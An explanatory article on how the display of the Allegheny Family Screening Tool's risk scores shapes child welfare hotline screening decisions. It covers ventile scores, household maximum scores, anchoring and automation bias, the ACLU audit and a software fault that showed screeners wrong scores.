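# How the display of a risk score affects child welfare hotline screeners

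## The hotline decision, risk scores and anchoring

A child welfare hotline takes reports of suspected abuse and neglect, called referrals, from teachers, doctors, neighbours and relatives. The United States has more than 3.6 million referrals a year, according to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. The worker who takes the referral, the screener, recommends whether to screen it in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Often nobody from the agency has met or spoken to the family at this point.

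Some agencies now give the screener a computed risk score before the decision. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began doing so in August 2016 with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that uses the county's records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties had adopted similar tools by 2024 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A tool can show the screener its score as a number, a colour, a named category or a recommended action, and screeners may find some of these harder to overrule than others.

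### One report, from call to decision

In an invented case, a school nurse in Pittsburgh calls the hotline about a nine-year-old boy who has worn the same clothes all week, comes in hungry most mornings and has told her there is nothing to eat at home. She suspects his mother drinks. He has a five-year-old sister, and the mother's boyfriend lives with them.

Pennsylvania law sorts such reports into two classes. Allegations of abuse fall under Child Protective Services, and the county must begin investigating them within 24 hours, regardless of its screeners' judgment. Most allegations of neglect, including the nurse's, fall under General Protective Services, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. These discretionary reports made up 85% of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan,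 2026). The AFST also generates a score for abuse reports, but the score can't affect whether they are screened in, because the county screened in all of them both before and after it introduced the tool. The evidence on the effect of Allegheny's displays therefore comes from discretionary reports, which are mainly about neglect, and doesn't show how a screener would weigh a low score against an allegation of a beating.

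The screener goes over the details with the nurse, adds the other people in the household and looks up each name in the county's data warehouse. The records there cover earlier child protection reports, mental health and drug treatment, homelessness services, jail and juvenile probation. Suppose the screener finds a referral from two years ago that a colleague screened out, and a two-month jail stay for the boyfriend. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that reading everything on everyone could take hours, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) puts the time for a typical referral at 30 to 60 minutes. The county's main argument for having a score is that screeners don't have time to read all the records.

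In the county's flow chart for the launch of the AFST, printed in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the screener first rates risk and safety from the information collected and then clicks to run the tool, so they should already have an opinion when the score appears. County rules require screeners to run the tool before anyone finalises the decision. Practice has not always matched the chart. In late 2017, an understaffed screening unit began sorting calls into piles by apparent seriousness before running any scores, and some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Some referrals get no score because the county has nothing beyond basic facts, such as age and address, on anyone involved; in April 2017 this was about one in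 ten.

The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor who has seen the same score makes the decision. In a few cases they first send someone to visit the family, which the county calls a field screen. Allegheny's screen-in rate at a given score therefore reflects the judgment of two people, and a supervisor's override can hide whether the screener followed the score. If the county screens the referral in, it goes to an investigator who never sees the score.

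*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a different arrangement in a large county in the western United States, where a supervisor and up to three caseworkers screen referrals together in one-hour sessions. A score may affect a group differently from how it affects one person working alone.

### From a probability to a label

The AFST's placement model estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener doesn't see these estimates, which might be 13% for the five-year-old girl and 8% for her brother.

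The developers ranked past records, one for each child on each referral, by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, or ventiles, so each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of those records. For example, the girl's 13% might fall in ventile 16 and the boy's 8% in ventile 13. The conversion preserves the order of the probabilities but not the size of the gaps between them. Predicted probabilities are close together at the bottom of the ranking and spread out at the top. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two children who both score 19 can therefore differ more in absolute risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10. They also concede that using a 1-to-20 scale was "not a principled decision".

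A score of 20 therefore does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10. When the developers tested the first model on records they had held back, courts had removed 36% of the children in the riskiest 7%, compared with 6% in the broad middle group where a score of 10 would fall. A screener could not infer that roughly sixfold difference from the scores alone. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, found that under the second version of the model, about 55% of the referrals in which a child scored 20 ended in a placement within two years. The top score thus marks a serious risk, but it also covers many children who stay at home.

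The tool then keeps only the highest score. The girl's 16 becomes the score for the whole referral, and the screener cannot tell which child produced it or whether the other scored 15 or 2. Keeping the highest score also means that referrals are not spread evenly across the ventiles, because a family with four children has four chances at a high score. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of the ranked records, but Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 24% of referrals met the second version's high-risk rule, which requires a score in that range and a child of 16 or younger. A screener who learned in training that 20 means "the top 5%" should expect to see it in more than one in twenty calls.

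A colour band or a category comes last. Colour without the number merges neighbouring scores, and it brings in a valuation that the probability lacked, since most people read green as safe and red as dangerous. A category merges more. The first AFST sorted referrals into low, medium and high, with a separate "mandatory screen-in" label for the highest placement scores, which a supervisor could still set aside. Before launch the developers applied these groups to past referrals:

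| Category | Share of referrals | Placed outside the home within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% |

The nurse's referral scored 16, which would count as high. About 91 in 100 referrals in that category did not lead to a placement within two years, so "high" is accurate only relative to other referrals, and a screener can't tell that from the label alone. The cut-off also makes a small difference look large. The county's high range ran from 15 to 20, so scores of 14 and 15 got different labels, while scores of 15 and 17 got the same one.

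The mandatory label also includes an instruction, which came from managers. They chose the threshold to capture as many as possible of the families in which a child had died or nearly died from abuse, and it captured 49% of those cases. That may well be a sensible policy, but the label combines it with a prediction, and a screener who reads "mandatory" can't tell how much of the label reflects each.

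### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring occurs when seeing a number shifts a later judgment toward it by more than the information in the number justifies. Psychologists have produced it even with numbers that their subjects watched come up at random. Suppose the screener would have rated the nurse's referral 10 on the 20-point scale, but sees a score of 16 and settles on 13. Anchoring accounts for any part of that three-point increase that the score's new information about the family doesn't justify, so if the information justifies all three points, no anchoring has occurred.

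*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes automation bias as following a tool's recommendation without noticing or considering available information that would show it to be wrong. This leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation. It would be an error of omission if the nurse's referral scored 3 and the screener closed it without taking in what she had said about food. It would be an error of commission if the referral scored 19 because the tool had matched the boyfriend to another man's jail record, and the screener sent an investigator although the file showed the mismatch. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found more over-reliance under time pressure and in complex tasks, both of which a hotline has, and less where people had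 to answer to others for their decisions.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even where it would have helped. An example is a screener who has ignored scores ever since seeing a 4 on a family in obvious crisis. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the right answer on the spot, and aversion in forecasting tasks, where nobody can. Screening involves both kinds of question. Someone could check whether the children have food tonight, but can only forecast whether a judge will remove them by the year after next. The older research therefore gives no firm reason to expect one tendency over the other at a hotline.

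Screeners can fully trust a risk score as a summary of a family's history and still decide against it, so disagreement alone is not a sign of aversion. The first version of the AFST did not consider the caller's allegations, so it could miss an acute danger the caller had just described. The second version added the type of allegation at the screeners' request. Haim and Vaithianathan note that the western county's model also leaves out the facts of the current report, and that its predictions do not fully match the legal test the screening team must apply.

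### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups who see different numbers before answering the same question:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For example, one group of screeners might read the nurse's report with a score of 6 attached and another with a score of 16, after which each screener gives their own rating from 1 to 20. If the median ratings are 9 and 13, the index is (13 − 9) ÷ (16 − 6) = 0.4. An index of 0 means the scores had no effect, and 1 means the median ratings were as far apart as the scores.

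Weight of advice follows a single person from a first judgment to a final one:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

The screener who went from 10 to 13 after seeing a 16 has a weight of advice of (13 − 10) ÷ (16 − 10) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the score gets 0 and someone who adopts it gets 1. When the first judgment is close to the score, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, moving from 15 to 17 after seeing a 16 gives a weight of 2. If the first judgment equals the score, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero.

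Both measures require answers on the same scale as the number shown, so they are suited to experiments rather than hotline records, which mostly contain yes-or-no decisions. Allegheny's screeners did rate referrals before running the tool, but they scored risk and safety from 1 to 3 each and multiplied the two. The result is on a different scale from the tool's ventile score, which runs from 1 to 20, so the two can't be used together in the formula.

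A deeper problem with both measures is that they don't distinguish a biased response from a sensible one. If the screener and the score are each right on average and err independently, the most accurate blend gives the score a weight equal to the screener's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. If the screener typically misses by 4 points and the score by 2, the best weight is 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8, and our screener, at 0.5, has moved too little. If the errors are swapped, the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the same 0.5 is too much.

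It is doubtful here too that the score is independent of the screener's own judgment. Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that the AFST uses only information the screener could also look up. A screener who raises the rating after reading about the boyfriend's jail stay, then raises it again after seeing a score of 16, may be counting the jail stay twice. A screener who lacked time to read the file would be right to adjust the rating more in response to the score.

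The anchoring index has a similar problem. If participants believe that the 6 or the 16 came from a working model, it is reasonable for them to move toward it, but the index counts that movement as bias. The index isolates anchoring only when people know, or ought to know, that the number is uninformative.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening decisions at Allegheny's hotline followed the score more closely after August 2016 than before, so the screeners had evidently taken notice of it. But the change also leaves unclear whether they weighed the score carefully or simply obeyed it, because both approaches lead to mostly the same decisions when the score is accurate.

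Screeners defer to a risk score when it settles a decision that their own evidence would have settled differently. This can be seen only when the score is wrong, when it is uninformative, or when the screener has better evidence against it. An agency could not ethically show its screeners false scores as an experiment, but a technical fault in Allegheny did so by accident in the AFST's first years, and those scores are now some of the most useful evidence on the subject. Not every wrong score is a test of deference, however. If a score is off by one point, the screener has almost no error to resist. If a score is badly wrong but nothing in the call or the file contradicts it, a screener who follows it has been misinformed, which is a different failing from deference.

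## What Allegheny's screeners have been shown since 2016

Allegheny County has redesigned the AFST's display more than once, so screeners in studies from different years did not all see the same display. The table lists the main arrangements, though sources disagree about some of the dates and cut-offs.

| Period | High scores | Low scores | All other referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Number, plus a "mandatory screen-in" alert if a placement score reached 18 | Number and the class "low" | Number and the class "medium" or "high" |
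| Late 2018 to October 2019 | "High-Risk Protocol" notice and no number, if the top score was above 17 and a child was young enough | "Low-Risk Protocol" notice and no number, if the top score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12 | Number on a green-to-red bar |
| From October 2019 | As before | The same notice, if the top score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7 | As before |

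### The first screen

Under the first version, a screener who ran the tool saw the referral's class and a number from 1 to 20 on a graphic called the thermometer. Referrals in the mandatory class brought up a different screen with an extra alert. In an early survey of 16 screeners, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, fewer than half found the thermometer helpful. The survey also asked about "dynamic text", nicknamed "Mad Libs" after the fill-in-the-blank game. The display apparently included sentences that the software completed for each family.

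For the first four months, some referrals had no score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe this as a limitation of the tool when the database held nothing on the children, while the county says it deliberately chose not to display scores built only from the basic facts of a referral. This changed on 1 December 2016, and both Cheng and Chouldechova and the county's evaluators exclude the earlier months from their analyses.

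The screen showed the highest score from two models across all children in the referral. One was the placement model, and the other, the re-referral model, estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of an older child who scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15 and can't tell whether it is a placement score or a re-referral score.

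Only a placement score could trigger the mandatory label, so screeners could see different displays for two referrals with the same score. If the nine-year-old in the nurse's report had scored 19 for re-referral, perhaps because neighbours kept calling, the screen would have shown 19 and "high", with no instruction. A placement score of 19 would have triggered the mandatory alert.

Sources disagree on the lowest score that triggered the alert. Cheng and Chouldechova give a placement score of 18 or higher, while the county's summary of its impact evaluation gives "above 18", which would mean only 19 and 20. The county's own projections fit 18 better, because it expected the alert to cover 24% of referrals. Each score covers 5% of the ranked child records, and Rittenhouse and colleagues count an average of 2.27 children on a discretionary referral, so scores of 19 and 20 could reach at most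 10% × 2.27, or about 23% of referrals, and only if no two children on the same referral both scored that high. The 23% and 24% come from different samples, but siblings share so much family history that an alert starting at 19 would in practice cover well under 23%.

Managers had set this threshold with deaths and near-deaths in mind, but the developers had only 123 such cases to work with. Only 18 of the incidents happened more than 50 days after the referral, late enough for the county to have had any chance of preventing them. The developers treated the cases as a marker of high-risk families and did not claim that the label would have saved those children. The label also had a practical purpose, because before the launch the hotline had been closing about a quarter of the referrals that it would cover.

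The reasons for the thermometer are harder to find. The county says there was "considerable debate" about how to present the scores, but its account gives the outcome and not the arguments. Managers' worries are clearer from the three-hour training before the launch. Trainers warned against too much confidence in the scores and against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits a view already held. They had screeners discuss what to do about a past referral before revealing its score. They also taught that the tool "does not mandate" any response and that the county could still screen out a referral with a high score, although the display screeners then used marked about one referral in four "mandatory".

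### Notices in place of numbers

The second version arrived in late 2018. The county dates it to December and Rittenhouse and colleagues to November, with a further update in January 2019 after a change in the available data. Vaithianathan and colleagues say the new look was meant to show staff that the model was new and improved. The developers also dropped the re-referral model, so the score now came only from the placement model. High re-referral scores could come from custody disputes, in which relatives call repeatedly about the same issue, and screeners found that the model often picked out calls that didn't seem to need an investigation. It also tended to over-represent Black children, and it added nothing to the placement model when the developers checked both against hospital records of injuries.

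In the larger change, screeners stopped seeing a number for many referrals. When the top score is above 17 and a child on the referral is young enough, the screen displays the words "High-Risk Protocol, High-Risk and Children Under Age 16 on Referral". The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must override it and justify the decision in writing. When the top score is low and there are no younger children, the screen displays a "Low-Risk Protocol" notice that recommends screening the referral out. Screening it in requires no one's approval, so the low-risk notice is much easier to set aside than the high-risk one.

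At first the high-risk notice covered 24% of referrals and the low-risk notice 4%. The other 72% showed a number and no recommendation.

The exact rules are a little uncertain at the edges:

- **Sixteen-year-olds.** Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk rule as requiring a child "age 16 years or younger", but the notice itself reads "Under Age 16". Rittenhouse and colleagues have the same discrepancy, with one age in their text and the other in the caption to their screenshots. A referral whose only child is 16 could fall on either side.
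- **A score of exactly 10.** The 2019 methodology report applies the first low-risk notice to scores below 11. An endnote by Rittenhouse and colleagues has it apply to scores below 10.
- **The later low-risk rule.** The same endnote dates a wider rule to October 2019: a top score of 12 or less and no child aged 6 or younger. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the same cut-offs.

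The October 2019 change affected more families than a two-point shift alone would have, because it also lowered the age limit from 12 to 7. Suppose the children in the nurse's referral were nine and seven and scored 11 and 8. In the summer of 2019 the screener would have seen an 11 and no recommendation, but by that winter would have seen a recommendation to close the case.

The designers describe the notices as "nudges", meaning that they steer a decision by changing what happens if nobody intervenes. That explains the default, but a default could also appear beside a number, and Vaithianathan and colleagues don't explain why the number was removed. One possible reason is that a supervisor who sees "18" may be tempted to treat the case as borderline, which is harder to do with a notice that looks the same for 18 and 20. But without the number, a supervisor deciding whether to override can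 no longer see how far above the threshold the family is.

The forecasts behind the notices are far from certain. The developers tested both rules on past referrals that the county had investigated. Under the high-risk rule, between 43% and 48% of the flagged referrals led to a child's placement within two years (the report gives both figures), and these made up a little over half of all the referrals that ended in placement. Under the original low-risk rule, 7.6% of the flagged referrals led to a placement. It is therefore a mistake for a screener to read "High-Risk Protocol" as a near-certainty or "Low-Risk Protocol" as an all-clear, and the screen no longer shows a number that might lead them to reconsider.

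The high-risk rule has one condition for score and one for age, and different children in a household can meet them. A household with a 17-year-old who scores 19 and a three-year-old who scores 4 gets the high-risk notice, because the 17-year-old meets the score condition and the three-year-old meets the age condition. Screeners can't tell from the notice that different children met the two conditions.

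### Colour, and the screen today

Colour is documented only from the second version onward. The county's description of the first screen mentions the number, the class and the alert, but no colours. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the second version's screen shows the number on a horizontal bar that shades from green at 1 to red at 20. A screenshot from February 2019 shows a 10 on this bar, with the words "Lower Risk", "Medium Risk" and "Higher Risk" beside it.

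This bar always shows the number along with the colour. The shading is continuous, so it doesn't separate a 14 from a 15 as the old class names did. Allegheny therefore offers no evidence on how screeners react to a colour band alone. Researchers also can't isolate the effect of adding colour to a number there, because the county changed the model, the graphic and the recommendations at about the same time.

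The notices also leave parts of the bar almost unused. A score of 18, 19 or 20 can appear only when every child on the referral is too old for the high-risk rule, which in practice means 16 or 17. For nearly all other referrals, the highest visible score is 17, just below the scores that trigger an instruction to investigate. Since October 2019, a score of 12 or below has appeared only if the referral includes a child of 6 or younger, so a screener who sees a green 5 can infer that the household includes a young child.

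Rittenhouse and colleagues published the newest description of the display in July 2026. They describe three possible screens in the present tense: a number, a high-risk notice or a low-risk notice. However, their referral data end in September 2019, and their main text presents the original low-risk cut-offs as current, although the endnote reports their replacement. The three-screen design is probably still in use. For the current low-risk rule, the October 2019 version is a safer assumption than the original, since the ACLU also believed it was in force in 2023.

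Version numbers are unreliable for dating a study. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that a third version was in use from July 2019. The ACLU's auditors call the model that the county was running in July 2021 "Version 2.1", a label of their own, and reserve "Version 3" for a later one. The two groups may be using different names for the same model.

### One number for a whole family

Because every version has kept only the highest score on a referral, the typical number on the screen is higher than the scale suggests.

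Suppose first that the scores on a referral are independent of one another, and that each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. The highest of *n* scores is *k* or less only if all of them are, and the chance of that is (*k*/20)ⁿ. The average of the highest score is then

average highest score = 20 − [(1/20)ⁿ + (2/20)ⁿ + … + (19/20)ⁿ]

With two scores, the sum in brackets is 2,470 ÷ 400, or about 6.2, which gives an average of 13.8. The table gives the average for larger numbers of scores.

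| Independent scores on the referral | Average highest score | Chance that the highest is 18 or more | Chance that the highest is 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 13.8 | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.5 | 39% | 13% |
| 4 | 16.5 | 48% | 6% |

Under the first version, a referral with two children had four scores, two from each model. Dropping the re-referral model cut that to two.

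Real scores rise less than this because they are correlated. Siblings usually share a mother, an address and a history of earlier reports, and the two models drew on the same records. If every score on a referral were identical, taking the maximum would change nothing and the average would stay at 10.5. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the caseloads of senior, junior and temporary screeners from December 2016 to July 2018 and found mean assessed scores of 14.2 to 14.6, which fall between the two extremes. A technical fault lowered scores more often than it raised them, so the scores shown on the screen averaged 13.1 to 13.5.

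A score of 10 was the middle of the scale for an individual child but clearly below average for a referral. A 14 looked elevated on the thermometer display but was about normal for a referral. A screener who read a 10 as "a typical case" would have overestimated that family's risk relative to the other families in the queue.

In the second version, the notices hide most of the highest numbers. In the simple case of two independent scores, removing every referral with an 18 or more lowers the average from 13.8 to 11.8. A 10 should therefore be closer to the middle of the numbers screeners see than it was in 2017, although the scale looks the same. A screener who had learned from experience with the first version what counts as a high number would have had to relearn it.

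### The ACLU's objections

The auditors obtained the county's records and the model's weights, and argued that the steps that turn a predicted probability into the score on the screen are policy choices presented as technical ones. They objected first to the use of ventiles, because a rank doesn't show how likely a removal is. The ACLU notes that fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed. That figure comes from work on the first version, but the second version's 55% hardly weakens the objection, since few people who hear "top 5%" would guess either figure. The ranking also compares children with older referrals, so a score of 20 in 2021 meant that a child's predicted risk would have been in the top 5% among referrals made between 2010 and 2014.

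The second objection, which the auditors call "risky by association", concerns the household's maximum score. They imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener all three scores, the alleged victim's score of 5, or the maximum of 18. Under its actual rules, the screener sees only a high-risk notice for the household.

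There is a reasonable case for scoring all the children on a referral, since the county investigates households, its staff had to assess every child long before the AFST existed, and the choice of which child to list as the victim is often somewhat arbitrary. These reasons don't require hiding which child is at risk, and showing three scores would take up little more of the screen than showing one. A screener who knew that the score of 18 belonged to the teenager could ask whether anything in the call concerned the teenager at all.

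The auditors also measured how the maximum and the cut-offs change who gets flagged. When they scored children individually, Black and non-Black families received most of the 20 scores at similar rates. When they applied the county's household rules, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households came out as high-risk. Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children, so household size doesn't explain the gap. These percentages come from a simulation on the 2010–2014 records, not from a count of notices that screeners saw.

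Small differences in the inputs can matter near a cut-off. The auditors found people in the data whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of behavioural health treatment. Where there was such a record, scores were up to 3 points higher. On Allegheny's screen, a move from 15 to 18 replaces a number that leaves the decision open with a notice that sets a default, so it matters more than it would on a plain 20-point scale.

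Another complaint is that the developers mostly tested the model on individual children, although screeners see one result per household. The auditors recalculated several accuracy measures by household and found that the tool often performed best when measured by child, as the developers had done. The criticism is only partly fair, because Vaithianathan and colleagues did report how the high-risk and low-risk rules performed on whole referrals, which is the source of the placement rates for the two notices. They did not report this for the numerical scores in between, which screeners see for most referrals.

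The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received no response by the time it published. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom designed the tool, later reported that racial gaps in screening decisions narrowed after the AFST's introduction. That finding is relevant to the auditors' worry about unequal treatment but not to their objections to the display, since a county could keep the same model and default and still show screeners each child's score.

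## How Allegheny screeners responded to wrong numbers

For two and a half years, until February 2019, the risk score shown to Allegheny screeners was often wrong. A software fault gave the AFST incorrect inputs when it ran during a call, so the shown score could differ from the assessed score, which the model produces from correct inputs. Cheng and Chouldechova report that screeners, who were deciding real cases, were unaware of the fault. Researchers can compare the two scores for much of that period.

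### How the scores went wrong

The main fault was in the live database queries, which returned zeros for some inputs when the family's records held other values. Allegheny County Department of Human Services has described a programming mistake that would have this effect. While a screener works on a referral, new entries sit in temporary "staging" tables and reach the permanent tables only later. Programmers had set some of the model's inputs to read from the permanent tables. In the nurse's case, the link between the boyfriend and the new referral might have existed only in a staging table at the time of the call. An input that counts jail stays among the adults on the referral would then miss him and return zero, and the model would score the referral as if he had never been jailed. The county does not explicitly connect this mistake to the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote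 in 2022 that neither they nor the county had been able to reproduce the fault.

Changes in people's roles after a call were a less important source of mismatch. If the screener first listed the mother as the alleged perpetrator and the county later listed the boyfriend, a recalculated score could differ from the original even though the software had worked properly.

A zero usually lowers the score, because records such as earlier referrals and jail stays tend to raise it. There are exceptions. For 45% of families, according to the county, receiving public benefits went with a lower score, so a missing benefits record could push the number up. De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 paper includes counts for 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017:

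| Shown score compared with assessed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Fewer than one score in four was exactly right, but most errors were small. The 2022 paper reports that the score was off by more than 5 points in 10% of cases, although that figure may refer only to the referrals with the highest placement risk. Testing whether screeners defer to the score requires large errors, but the main analyses mostly pool these with the small ones.

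The county had tested the software before launch, but the tests were unlikely to reveal this fault. Its data warehouse scored people from past records, and researchers checked the results against their own calculations. Staff had finished entering those records long before, so the permanent tables were complete. After launch, managers reviewed monthly quality reports, which the county later admitted were not enough. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, and saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace a score back to its sources easily.

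In an early county survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. Many of their complaints were that the tool missed a family's current circumstances, which even a correctly calculated score could miss. Still, these doubts could have led to some algorithm aversion, and screeners may have deferred to the tool less than if its scores had always seemed right.

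A separate problem was that some referrals had no score in the first four months. De-Arteaga and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that until the end of November 2016, newborns' scores appeared as 0, a value that is not on the 20-point scale. Because the screen shows only the highest score on a referral, screeners would have seen the 0 only when no other child had a score. The 0 reflected a limit of the software, not a forecast, so a screener who read it as "very low risk" would have been misled. Neither paper examines how screeners reacted to it. The missing scores also complicate comparisons of the months just before and after the launch, because the researchers drop unscored referrals from the later period but keep similar ones in the earlier period.

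The county's current web page on the AFST does not mention this fault or any later scoring error. The page is a short overview, so the omission is only weak evidence that the scores have been right since 2019.

### Referrals with the same shown score

If screeners decided by the score alone, they would screen in referrals with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 11,802 referrals. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate, referrals on families already under investigation, and referrals with no score.

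Across the whole scale, screeners' decisions tracked the assessed score more closely than the shown score, even though they could see only the shown score. They screened in about 30% of referrals with the lowest shown scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose shown score was too low and around 30% of the rest.

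The investigations mostly supported the screeners' judgment. Among screened-in referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose shown scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families. The score could not have influenced the investigators directly, because they never see it.

This is strong evidence that screeners didn't defer completely to the score, but it may still have influenced them. Suppose a screener's level of concern about a family is the average of the shown score and their own reading of the case, which matches the assessed score. A family correctly shown as 12 gets a 12, while a family shown as 12 but assessed at 18 gets a 15. The screener will investigate the second kind of family more often, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found, even though the wrong score lowered the screener's concern by three points.

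Screeners also did not need to notice any error. Their judgments overlapped with the model's scores before the county had a model. In data from January 2015 to July 2016, the correlation between the screen-in rate and the assessed score, which the researchers calculated afterwards, was 0.90. Screeners who kept using the call and the file would have departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, because that information contradicted the wrong scores more often.

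### Two families assessed at 16

Isolating the effect of the displayed score would require families who are alike except for what the screen shows. For example, two families, the Reeds and the Coles, might both have an assessed score of 16, but because of the fault, the screen shows 16 for the Reeds and 11 for the Coles. Screeners who ignored the displayed score would investigate both families equally often. Screeners who relied on it completely would treat the Coles like a family with a score of 11, and screeners who gave it some weight would fall in between. None of these approaches would make the Coles more likely than the Reeds to be investigated.

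Yet families like the Coles were more likely to be screened in. In their 2022 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a regression on 23,626 referrals, 12,680 from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. They controlled for the assessed score, the month of the year, the individual screener, the types of allegation, and whether the referral should have had a mandatory label and did. A too-low score added 0.53 to the log-odds of a screen-in, and a too-high score added 0.17. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a referral that would otherwise have had an even chance of being screened in, a too-low score raised that chance to 63%, and a too-high score raised it to 54%.

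In the same regression, each additional point of assessed score added about 0.06. A score that was too low went with as much extra screening as a rise of more than 8 points in assessed risk. By that estimate, screeners treated the Coles like a family assessed at 24, although the scale stops at 20. The 24 isn't literal, because the relationship between risk and decisions isn't a straight line, but the effect is large enough to need an explanation.

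Skill at correcting errors can't be the explanation, because a screener who fully corrected the wrong number would have treated the Coles as a 16. Families with too-low scores must have differed from the others in ways that the assessed score missed and that screeners could see. A false zero creates an error only when the true value isn't zero, so the fault probably affected families with long records most, and those records may have worried screeners more than they affected the model's score. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that the errors were not random by training two statistical models to predict the gap between shown and assessed scores from the case data. Both did substantially better than guessing.

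They then ran the same regression on whether the county accepted a screened-in family for services or reopened a closed case. A too-low score added 1.02 to the log-odds of that outcome, so at the same assessed score, families like the Coles more often turned out to need help. This result covers only the referrals that screeners sent on, but stricter screening doesn't explain it. If a low score had led screeners to send on only the most serious cases, they would have screened in fewer of these families, and they screened in more.

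The 0.53 is therefore the additional concern these families would have raised under a correct score, minus any reduction caused by the wrong score. If the additional concern was worth 0.53, the wrong score had no effect. If it was worth 1.0, the wrong score reduced it by 0.47. In that case, assuming the Reeds had an even chance of an investigation, the Coles would have had a 73% chance under the correct score, and the error cut it to 63%. The data are consistent with either possibility.

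De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners "avoided errors of omission", meaning that they did not close serious cases just because the score was low. This is a fair description of the screeners as a group, but some children may still have missed an investigation because their score was low.

### Why the two analyses have different base rates

The percentages in the 2020 paper can't be combined with the 2022 regression because the two papers give different screen-in rates for the hotline. The 2020 paper gives about 45% both before and after the launch. The 2022 paper covers the same months and describes the same exclusions, but gives 63% before the launch and 57% after. Neither paper explains the difference.

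The sample after the launch shrank from 11,802 referrals to 10,946, too little to explain the gap. Even if the county had screened out all 856 missing referrals, dropping them would have raised the screen-in rate only from 45% to about 49%. The 2022 paper also has more screen-ins, 6,255 compared with the roughly 5,300 implied by the 2020 figures. The researchers must have changed either their definition of a screen-in or their selection of referrals in a way they don't describe.

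In both versions of the paper, the county accepted around 1,100 families for services after the launch, so the additional screen-ins in the 2022 paper were mostly referrals that did not lead to services. The researchers may have begun to count field screens, the preliminary home visits, as screen-ins, but this is a guess. The county reports a screen-in rate of 41% for the first version of the AFST, and Cheng and Chouldechova report 43% for an overlapping period, so the 2022 rate is unusual. Comparisons within each paper are still informative if the unexplained change affected right and wrong scores about equally.

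### Holding the shown score fixed

Cheng and Chouldechova studied the same fault. Like De-Arteaga and colleagues in 2020, they compared referrals with the same shown score, but they used a regression to account for other differences. Their data included both the shown and the assessed score for 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018.

Among referrals with the same displayed score, screeners screened in those whose scores were too low 27 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. Controlling also for the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 16 points, and adding facts about the referral, such as the allegations and the ages of the people involved, reduced it to 12. More than half of the apparent error correction was therefore related to timing, supervisors and the content of the report. The remaining 12 points reflect other things that screeners or supervisors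 responded to, which could include the records that the software had missed. Screeners screened in referrals with too-high scores only about 4 points less often than correctly scored ones.

These results can be set beside the 2022 regression. If screeners gave some weight to the number and some to their own evidence, both kinds of comparison should have predictable results:

| Comparison | Score too low | Score too high |
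|---|---|---|
| Same shown score: expected | More screen-ins | Fewer screen-ins |
| Same shown score: found by Cheng and Chouldechova | +12 percentage points | −4 percentage points |
| Same assessed score: expected | Fewer screen-ins | More screen-ins |
| Same assessed score: found by De-Arteaga and colleagues in 2022 | +0.53 log-odds | +0.17 log-odds |

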